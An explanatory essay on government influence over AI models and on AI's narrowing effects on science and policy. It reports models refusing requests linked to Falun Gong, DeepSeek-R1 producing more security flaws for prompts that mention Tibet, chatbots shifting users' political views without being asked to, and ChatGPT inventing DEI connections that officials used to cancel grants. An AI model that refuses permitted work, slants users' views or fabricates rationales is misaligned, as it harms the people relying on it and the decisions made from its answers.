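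The main objection to the new term, "super intelligence", is that it already had a meaning. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) calls it an existing term of art, and researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), the linguist Tony Thorne asked whether consensus or decree should determine labels for technology. He also asked ChatGPT to choose between the terms, and its answer favoured "AI" because "super intelligence" can make a prediction sound like a description of something that exists. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

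Research agencies changed their wording within weeks. NSF's page on AI research is now headed "Super Intelligence". On 23 October NIH issued *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), which copies the legal definition of AI but replaces "Artificial" with "[Super]". The White House also applied the term to older programmes. The Genesis Mission, which it launched in November 2025 to use artificial intelligence in science, appears on its new website as an "SI-for-Science initiative".

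Federal agencies have complied unevenly with the Trump administration's rebranding of AI as "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that half of the 12 Energy Department projects in an announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their own names. The penalties are mild so far, though Trump called people who keep the old term "the enemy". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal NASA documents and meeting recordings to describe how top officials pushed to speed up the change. In November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, interrupted a briefing on a nationwide halt to air travel to correct a reporter who had said "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*,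 thought Mullin might have been joking.

There is no sign yet that the order has changed any research, and little reason to expect it to, because the definition is the same and a scientist can comply by replacing the term "AI". It could do more harm to the older idea of superintelligence. Kuhn held that scientific terms get their meaning from their contrast with one another, and inside the federal government "AI" and "superintelligence" now mean the same thing. An official who wants to warn about machines that exceed human abilities needs a longer phrase. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep the term for systems that are near or past that level. Legislators who used the order's definition in a ban would also outlaw spam filters, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations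 for goals that people set.

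## How do political rules about words enter AI systems?

Governments can influence a chatbot's answers at three stages, though calling it "super intelligence" does not change what it says. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, its training data, from which it picks up facts and associations between words. A government can add large amounts of text to this data or remove text from it. Engineers then tune the model, using example answers and ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions helpfully and declines some requests. A government can set rules for this tuning. Finally, somebody gives the model a task by typing an instruction, called a prompt, and a government can type the prompt itself.

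### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

In March 2025 two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created to cut spending, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities. The endowment funds research in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy, and its staff had already rated every grant made since January 2021 for its connection with DEI and "gender ideology". One official, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to end among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He put short descriptions of the projects into ChatGPT, asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", and requested a yes or no with an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI. According to the ruling in the lawsuit that followed, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), he did not know how ChatGPT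 understood the term.

Fox had earlier made a keyword list, which included "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality". ChatGPT could construct a connection even where no listed word appeared. It returned "Yes" for an edition of all the surviving laws inscribed in classical Rome, because the edition would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. It also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, and a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs. It flagged a North Carolina museum's $349,000 grant for new heating and air conditioning, explaining that better preservation would give "greater access to diverse audiences" (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*). Rogelberg counted 11 grants for such equipment among the descriptions, two of which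 ChatGPT had flagged.

Researchers who know the listed words can avoid them, as many economists apparently did. Careful wording helps much less against a question as loose as Fox's, because a model can connect almost any topic involving people with diversity.

Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals (91 per cent), but the two numbers come from different lists. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT. The 1,057 "DEI" grants on his later spreadsheet combined its answers with the staff's own ratings. The often-quoted 97 per cent is the share of the endowment's active grants that the officials ended. After finishing the DEI list, they turned to roughly 400 other grants from the Biden years and ended most of those too, so a "No" from ChatGPT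 saved few grants. The officials refused to put any grant related to DEI on the list of those to keep, which made a "Yes" matter more.

The government argued in court that the officials were carrying out presidential orders and reducing discretionary spending, and that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected both arguments on 7 May 2026. She accepted that a government has some discretion over the aims of its grant programmes, but held that it may not withdraw money because it dislikes the ideas a project expresses. She also ruled that ChatGPT and the government were not separate actors. The officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and spared the grant. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations,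 as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) records.

The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know the explanations came from ChatGPT. When lawyers showed him some of them, he agreed they did not make sense. Like the label "Mendelist-Morganist" in 1948, ChatGPT let people judge work in a field they did not know. Two officials with no background in the humanities sorted more than a thousand projects in about three weeks, and ChatGPT also supplied reasons.

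### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model it neither owns nor uses, because engineers collect much of their training data from the open web. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two Chinese encyclopedias that engineers use as training data. Volunteers write the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Chinese government blocks. Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries, and the Chinese company that runs it reviews every edit before it appears. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, its contributors may cite only government media. When the researchers tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement" of 1989, the site returned an error.

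They studied word embeddings, an older and simpler technique than today's language models. A program reads the text and gives each word a position in a space of 300 dimensions, so that words that often appear together end up close to each other. The cosine of the angle between two words measures how close they are. For each political word *t*, Yang and Roberts calculated:

*s*(*t*) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

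In an invented example, "election" has an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with words like "stability" and 0.35 with words like "chaos". Its score is 0.20 minus 0.35, or −0.15, which means the word is more closely associated with disorder than with order in that text. Yang and Roberts compared the scores from the two encyclopedias and divided the difference by the standard deviation. By convention, a result of 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one.

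Measured against a vocabulary of stability and chaos, words for democracy scored 0.50 lower in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, words for freedom 0.62 lower, and words for protests and petitions 0.66 lower. Words for the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher. When the researchers used a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words instead, the results for democracy and the Party held, but the differences for freedom and protest disappeared.

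On the general dictionary, however, dissidents were associated with more positive words in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contained too little about them to form strong associations. They found that Wikipedia had more links to two thirds of the 18 names they checked, despite being much smaller. Here censorship had left out information about dissidents instead of portraying them negatively. The method also required dropping any word that appeared in only one of the two sets, so it could not detect an idea that censors had removed completely.

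The researchers then used each set of embeddings to train programs that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. With the best of three methods, the Baidu version got 82.8 per cent right and the Wikipedia version 81.6, but they made different mistakes. The Baidu version tended to rate headlines about freedom and protest more negatively, though the gap was small with that method. A developer who checked only the overall accuracy would have missed this difference. Yang and Roberts concede that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from that of other differences between the encyclopedias, such as who chooses to write for them.

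Both researchers later took part in a larger study of modern language models, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The team searched an open collection of web text for passages that matched Chinese state media, including newspaper articles printed from government scripts. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned some political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of the copied text.

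Waight and colleagues tested whether this text affects answers by giving an open model, Llama 2, further training on different kinds of Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were, nearly 80 per cent of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. Unscripted news from state-controlled media and ordinary Chinese web text had the same effect, but more weakly. In one published example, the original model's answer to "Is China an autocracy?" was yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". The word "democracy" remained but had taken on the Party's meaning, much as in Soviet newspeak.

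Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half for questions on other subjects. The team also examined 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. These comparisons between languages cannot rule out that people who write in Chinese simply think better of China. The difference between scripted and unscripted news in the training experiment is harder to explain that way, because the team had matched the articles by topic and date.

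Messing (2026), who co-wrote the original study, repeated its main tests on current models and found that the pattern had not faded. Across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more favourable answers (a correlation of −0.89). Newer models also completed state media phrases from memory much more often than older models had.

The problem is probably worse in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million articles from state media, estimates that state media account for as much as 17.8 per cent of web text in Uyghur. A model has few other sources from which to learn Uyghur, or what people say in it about their own situation.

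This evidence concerns politics much more than science. In the open collection, documents about football and the weather matched state media no more often than average. Waight's team came closest to science in a small test on vaccination schedules, which suggests that official health advice affects answers too. That could help a parent who wants their own country's schedule. The grant summaries that NIH rewrote are also free to copy, so future models may learn the 2025 descriptions of those projects.

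Some developers respond by filtering their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda, partly by using a Latvian regulator's list of restricted sites and partly by filtering Russian text on certain topics. The paper argues that Russian law punishes people who contradict the official view on subjects such as LGBT rights, so what remains online reflects legal suppression rather than a consensus among Russians. The argument is reasonable, but the filtering uses one government's list to correct for another's censorship. Filtering a whole topic may also remove writing by the few Russians who contradicted the official view.

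### Rules for what a model may answer

China also regulates the answers that AI systems give. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Laboratories that do not serve the public are exempt. A technical document from February 2024 set numerical standards for these duties. A company should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. Its model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of another set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot comply by having its model refuse all political questions.

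The same measures require companies to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate. Western companies also make models refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for building weapons, and defenders of the Chinese rules can point to this. Unlike those refusals, the Chinese restrictions on criticism of the government benefit the government that wrote them.

Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the most favourable answers about China in both English and Chinese. Its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". In the training experiments, state media had the strongest effect in Chinese, so tuning may partly explain why a model would favour the government equally in English. Another possible cause is that the model learned from a larger share of Chinese text than its American competitors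 did.

Political tuning may also affect technical work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on tests that asked an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, to write computer programs and added irrelevant details about the customer. Without politically sensitive details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt placed the customer's industrial equipment in Tibet, 27 per cent did. The model also refused nearly half of the requests made on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to treat certain words negatively had affected its other behaviour when those words appeared, but did not conclude that anyone had planned this. This was one company's test of one model, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of answers about physics or medicine.

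American rules apply only to what the federal government buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The administration had a real example in Google, which in 2024 suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures. Developers do steer their models, and a government may reasonably object to paying for the result.

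However, the order names only one kind of ideology, DEI. It does not mention xAI, which had acknowledged two months earlier that a change to its software had steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic. Fox had left DEI undefined, but the order defines it partly by listing ideas, so that in AI it includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Social scientists study these concepts and disagree about them, and a company could read the passage as advice to keep them out of its chatbot's answers. The order allows a model to express ideological judgments when users ask for them, so a sociologist could still get an explanation of intersectionality.

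The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance to agencies is milder than the order. Under it, agencies mainly ask vendors for documents, such as a model description and an acceptable use policy, and for a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay to shut its system down. It is not known whether any company has retuned a model in response. If a company sells the same model to agencies and the public, any change would reach both, including researchers who have never applied for a federal grant.

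Tuning often hides knowledge without removing it. Early in 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 prompts about subjects that China censors, and released a version that answered questions the original had avoided. The retraining may have taught the model some new facts, but it was far too short to teach it modern Chinese history from scratch. The original must have already learned much of that history and, like a scientist who censors himself, left it out of its answers. Producing something closer to the loss of a concept requires removing the relevant text from the training data.

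### What a model loses when a subject is missing

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, set out to publish models that anyone could download but that would not help anyone make a biological weapon, an aim few people would dispute. They trained several versions of the same model, some on all the text and others on text from which filters had removed documents about dangerous biology. One of the lighter filters removed only 0.94 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models performed much worse on dangerous biology and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. Long retraining meant to restore the missing knowledge did not do so, although such retraining can quickly undo a refusal that engineers have added by tuning.

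The filtered models lacked the removed facts but could still reason with them when somebody put them in the prompt. A user can therefore make up for a politically banned subject by supplying a document, but only if the user knows that the document exists. A biology student in 1950 whose textbook left out Mendel's ratios would have had no reason to ask for them, and a model trained on the same textbooks would not have mentioned them.

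A model may also give no sign that anything is missing. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes one trained on Classical Chinese, the written language of imperial China. Given the prompt "the internet", it produced an account of manufacturing quotas in the style of Qing dynasty officials. It described Bitcoin in terms of the ritual jade of the Zhou dynasty, and artificial intelligence in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma. Its answers were all grammatical but wrong. Soviet students, by contrast, had at least heard the gene described as an error.

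### Models trained only on old books

If engineers can keep a whole period's ideas out of a model, they can test whether it develops ideas beyond its vocabulary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text written before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that either result would be useful, since success would show a path to discovery by AI and failure would reveal something about its limits.

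*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a modern model to behave as if it knew nothing after a certain date does not reliably remove later knowledge. A modern model's apparent insight can also be memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model could pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted an existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's account, which relied on an invisible medium called the aether. The model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials when the names were present, but in 48 per cent, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced every name and symbol. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever the letters are.

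To build a model that preserves an old way of thinking, engineers have to train it from the beginning on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. To teach it to answer questions without introducing modern language, the researchers used example answers that contained only words from an old source passage and a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". This controlled vocabulary more strictly than Soviet editors did. Even so, keeping out later knowledge is difficult. Talkie, a larger model that was supposed to know nothing after 1930, correctly identified the American president in 1936.

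Luo's team did not test whether its model could reach later ideas. The programmer Michael Hla tested this with GPT-1900 in his project *Machina Mirabilis*. He gave the model the results of famous experiments and asked for explanations. It occasionally produced sentences close to later physics, such as a statement that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but he thought it was too small to reason properly. In his notes on another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, he writes that the standard base model had seen some text from after 1900. Max Planck introduced the quantum in December 1900, and Einstein applied it to light in 1905, so a few later documents could account for the statement about light.

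Models trained on old text are still too weak for us to learn much from their failures. Luo and colleagues' model got 43.3 per cent right on a set of easy school science questions, compared with 77.4 per cent for a modern model about half its size. On a harder set it got 27.9 per cent, little better than guessing among four answers. Because these tests are written in modern English for modern pupils, it is hard to tell, as Luo's team points out, whether a model cannot reason or is only unfamiliar with the language of the questions.

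## Do AI tools narrow the questions that scientists and policymakers ask?

A biologist who asks a chatbot what to study next gets suggestions that depend on the model's training data and on how its developers tuned it. If thousands of biologists ask the same chatbot, they may all miss the same questions. This narrowing is unintended, unlike political filtering, in which a government's rules affect what a model leaves out, as in China. But anything that makes scientists converge on a model's suggestions would also spread omissions that a government had caused.

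### One omission, many users

An invented example shows why sharing a tool matters. Suppose each of 100 scientists has a 90 per cent chance of overlooking a promising question. If they search independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If they all rely on one model with the same 90 per cent chance of overlooking it, the chance that they all miss it is 90 per cent. The model is no worse than any one scientist, so the higher risk comes entirely from sharing it. If 20 of the 100 also keep looking on their own, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

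Scientists have never been fully independent, since they read the same journals, and few rely on AI alone to find their questions. But many use the same tool and ask it for ideas. In an earlier survey by the publisher Wiley, 81 per cent of the researchers who used AI used ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Scientists who already had a specific question usually asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Those still exploring directions often asked it to suggest what to investigate, and an omission could do the most harm at that stage.

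Models from different companies can also share an omission. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had language models generate hypotheses from puzzles in recent papers, then had more than 5,000 of the papers' authors judge them. Every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict that a treatment or cause has no effect, far less often than the authors did. A likely cause is that journals prefer to publish positive results, so null results were already scarce in the literature the models learned from. Political control is a less likely cause, because no government has a reason to suppress null hypotheses.

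A political omission could spread in the same way. If a government removes a subject from public text that several companies collect, their models may all mention it less, even to scientists in countries with no such rule. Studies have shown that state media can influence models' answers to political questions. Nobody seems to have traced the effect all the way from a government's rule to a question that foreign scientists failed to ask.

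### Do papers that use AI cover less ground?

The largest attempt to measure narrowing is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained a program to recognise papers that used AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

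To measure the range of topics, the team gave each paper a position based on its title and abstract, much as word embeddings do for single words. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the average position *c*, and measured how far the most distant paper *p* lay from it:

knowledge extent = largest value of ‖*p* − *c*‖

In 1,000 measurements of AI papers and 1,000 of other papers, the AI papers typically covered 4.63 per cent less ground and were narrower in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. By a second measure, which does not depend on the single most distant paper, AI papers were also more concentrated on a few problems.

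Hao's team writes that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", and news coverage has repeated the claim. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the team compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI by the team's definition, so scientists as a whole could have kept studying all the same topics. Some of the difference may also come from wording, since abstracts that all mention neural networks would probably be measured as more similar whatever their subjects.

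The bigger problem for anyone worried about chatbots is how the study defines AI use. The program looked for it only in titles and abstracts. The most common methods it found included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that Karl Pearson introduced in 1901. A chemist who got an idea from ChatGPT but did not mention it in the abstract would count as not having used AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss such uses. Their results mostly describe scientists who used machine learning to analyse data, many of them years before chatbots existed.

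Their explanation also concerns data. Researchers used more AI on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity, the impact of earlier work on it and its priority for funders had almost no relation to AI use. Later evidence about chatbots fits this pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, and Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used the model most where it already performed well, not on the problems they considered hardest. James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, said in a radio story carried by WKMS (2026) that if everyone relied on AI for research directions it would be "a public goods problem". A safe, data-rich topic may be the best choice for each scientist's career, but science may suffer if they all choose one.

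Hao's team also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They call this "lonely crowds", where many people work on a popular problem without engaging with one another. But papers citing an AI paper span a slightly wider range of topics (3.46 per cent wider) than papers citing a non-AI paper. A single AI paper therefore does not seem to narrow the work that follows it, and the narrowing appears only when a field's AI papers are taken together.

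### Proposals that resemble last year's grants

Grant proposals provide better evidence about chatbots, because researchers write them before they do the work. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,700 confidential proposals to NSF and NIH from two large American universities, including rejected ones, and 131,000 public awards. All had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

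To estimate how much of an abstract a language model had written or revised, the research team had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They defined an abstract's distinctiveness as its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked abstracts within each agency and year. They also compared each researcher's work with other work by the same person, so the results do not simply reflect differences between people who like chatbots and those who don't.

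The more AI involvement an abstract showed, the less distinctive it was, in both proposals and awards. The differences were modest. On a 100-place ranking of distinctiveness, NSF awards with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) ranked about five places lower than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile). At NIH, the difference was about four places.

To test whether only the wording had changed, Qian's team had a model rewrite the old abstracts without changing their science. The abstracts' distinctiveness stayed nearly the same, so the AI-assisted proposals seem to have differed in substance. The cause is less clear. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) attributes the loss to the tools in its headline, but Qian and colleagues call their results correlations. Researchers may, for example, use chatbots mainly for their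 safer proposals and write the ambitious ones carefully themselves. The AI-assisted proposals were also no further from the researchers' own earlier work, so people were staying in their own lines of research while moving closer to what the agency usually funded.

At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to win funding, and the awards led to about 5 per cent more papers, though not significantly more highly cited ones. The team found no such advantage at NSF. If the NIH result is causal, researchers there have a reason to keep writing proposals that resemble recent awards.

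AI tools could most plausibly pass on political filtering unintentionally by steering proposals towards what an agency has recently funded. The distinctiveness measure compares each proposal with the agency's awards from the year before, and models learn partly from public award records. If an agency stopped funding research on a subject for political reasons, a tool that pulls proposals towards recent awards would pull them away from that subject, even if its developer had never heard of the policy. Researchers would see only helpful advice about what reviewers like. This filtering would be harder to notice than a list of flagged words, and it would not depend on researchers fearing a penalty.

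The study cannot show whether this has happened, because it did not examine flagged subjects and its latest grants started in 2025, when the screening had only begun. NIH rewrote award summaries that year, which might have affected the public records. But that can't explain the whole pattern, because the same pattern appeared in the confidential proposals, which came from the universities.

### Tools that open new questions

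AI can also widen the range of research. AlphaFold2, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Laboratories had determined about 130,000 shapes this way since the 1970s, and in July 2021 biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted ones.

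Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release of AlphaFold as a natural experiment. Only 8 per cent of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database already had a shape determined by experiment. Biologists learned little new from AlphaFold about these proteins and a great deal about the rest. After 2021, basic research on the proteins without a known shape rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on those with one, and the effect was larger towards the end of the period. Papers about the newly predicted proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold.

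Laboratories went on determining protein shapes by experiment at almost the same rate as before, using the predictions as starting points. But Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins. They suggest that basic research has to come first, and their estimates for drugs are noisy. The comparison is also relative, so it shows that biologists' attention shifted towards neglected proteins but not how much of the research was additional. Sun, Choi and Yin use the same release in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* to argue that AI can expand the range of research.

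These results are compatible with those of Hao's team. AI draws scientists to topics that have data, and AlphaFold supplied data about proteins that had none. A chatbot that summarises published papers cannot do the same for a neglected subject, because few papers exist to summarise. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise expect the gains to differ between fields, with data-rich biology benefiting more than physics, where researchers have few unexplained observations to work from.

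Scientists give mixed reports on whether AI narrows their research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of 637 British and American scientists by researchers from Google and MIT. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Most also reported broader research agendas. But about half said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to an interview with Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

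A longer list of hypotheses is weak evidence of a wider range, because a hundred hypotheses may be variations on one idea. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, although he thought many were worth considering. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also sells the tools, as do the companies behind the ChatGPT and Claude studies. Both answers could still be true. A scientist may read more widely with a chatbot's help, end up with more ideas than there is laboratory time to test, and choose the one most likely to work.

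### Writing with a slanted assistant

Officials and legislators mostly use chatbots to summarise, draft and suggest arguments. The closest evidence on how this might affect their judgement comes from experiments with slanted assistants, though the participants were members of the public.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to write sentences praising it, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, participants' own opinions had also moved towards the side their assistant favoured.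 The experiment covered one topic, on which many people may not have had firm views.

Members of the same group later tested more contentious subjects, such as standardised testing, the death penalty and fracking. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about such issues. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that it was slanted. The assistant influenced people more than simply reading the same kind of suggestions did, so the act of writing seems to matter. Warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

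Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that labeling AI-written text did not significantly reduce its influence either. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policy proposals, and told some of them that an AI had written the text. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Jillian Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to an official's work. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a chatbot and then, as the mayor of an imaginary city, divided money between services such as education and public safety. Participants moved towards the chatbot's political slant even when it opposed their own party's. People who knew more about AI seemed less affected, but the relationship was weak.

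In all these cases the researchers chose the slant or wrote the message. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) tested models that nobody had instructed to persuade. After 935 American voters discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with commercial chatbots, Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. So a slant that users never asked for can also influence them, at least in the short term.

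A user would experience such a slant the same way whether a developer introduced it by accident or a government required it. But these experiments measured which side people took, not whether they considered a narrower range of options. A person can change sides while still considering the same options.

### Officials and their chatbots

Officials use these tools. In early 2025 *New Scientist* obtained ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary who renamed the AI Safety Institute. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That summer the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used chatbots for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the opposite. The British government gave Microsoft's AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months in 2024, and they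 reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

Kyle's question about small businesses could be a case of framing, since a list of reasons for slow adoption implies that businesses should adopt AI faster. But as a minister responsible for technology, he probably thought so already. Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite view might even lead him to consider more options.

One law is an example of an AI tool widening what policymakers consider. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. By his account, the draft included ideas he had not thought of, such as a deadline for replacing the meter. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

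A case from April 2025 shows how hard it is to trace AI's influence on policy. The White House calculated its new "reciprocal" tariffs largely by dividing the American trade deficit with each country by the goods imported from it, then halving the result. *The Verge* reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave versions of this calculation when users asked for an easy way to set tariffs. Their similar answers suggest that consulting several chatbots would not have produced a different approach. But officials may not have consulted any of them, since a person could easily have come up with such a simple formula.

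The cancellation of humanities grants remains the best-documented effect of a chatbot on a government decision. Even in that case, the officials had arrived intending to cut grants, so they had framed the question before they used ChatGPT.

Nobody seems to have compared the number of options in policy papers that officials wrote with and without a chatbot on the same problem. Government archives hold the drafts, but the prompts may be harder to obtain. A simpler approach would be an experiment in which a ministry gives several teams the same brief, randomly assigns an AI assistant to some of them, and asks outside experts to list the options each team missed. For now, claims that chatbots narrow policy rest on experiments with the public and on anecdotes.

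### Which remedies work?

Using several AI models reduces this narrowing less than the number of products suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found similar convergence on questions with no right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

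Comparing several models may help researchers detect political filtering, since governments filter different things. A researcher who asks a Chinese and an American model the same question about Chinese politics, or asks it in both Chinese and English, can sometimes spot the slant by comparing the answers. This doesn't help with subjects that are missing from both answers.

Language models can give more varied answers when prompted for variety. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch had GPT-4 propose new products for college students. With ordinary prompts, its ideas were less varied than those of groups of people. When told to list ideas first and then revise them to be bolder and more different, it produced ideas almost as varied as the human groups'. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked models for several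 answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, instead of a single answer. This raised the diversity of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

Products and stories are easier to vary than research. A student loses nothing by proposing a strange desk lamp, but testing a strange hypothesis may take a year in the laboratory, so scientists could get a more varied list and still pick the safest item on it. The scientists in Codreanu's survey already had more hypotheses than they could test, so money for unusual projects or cheaper experiments may help them more. This is closer to what Hao and colleagues recommend, which is AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. Their proposal is untested as a policy, although AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent.

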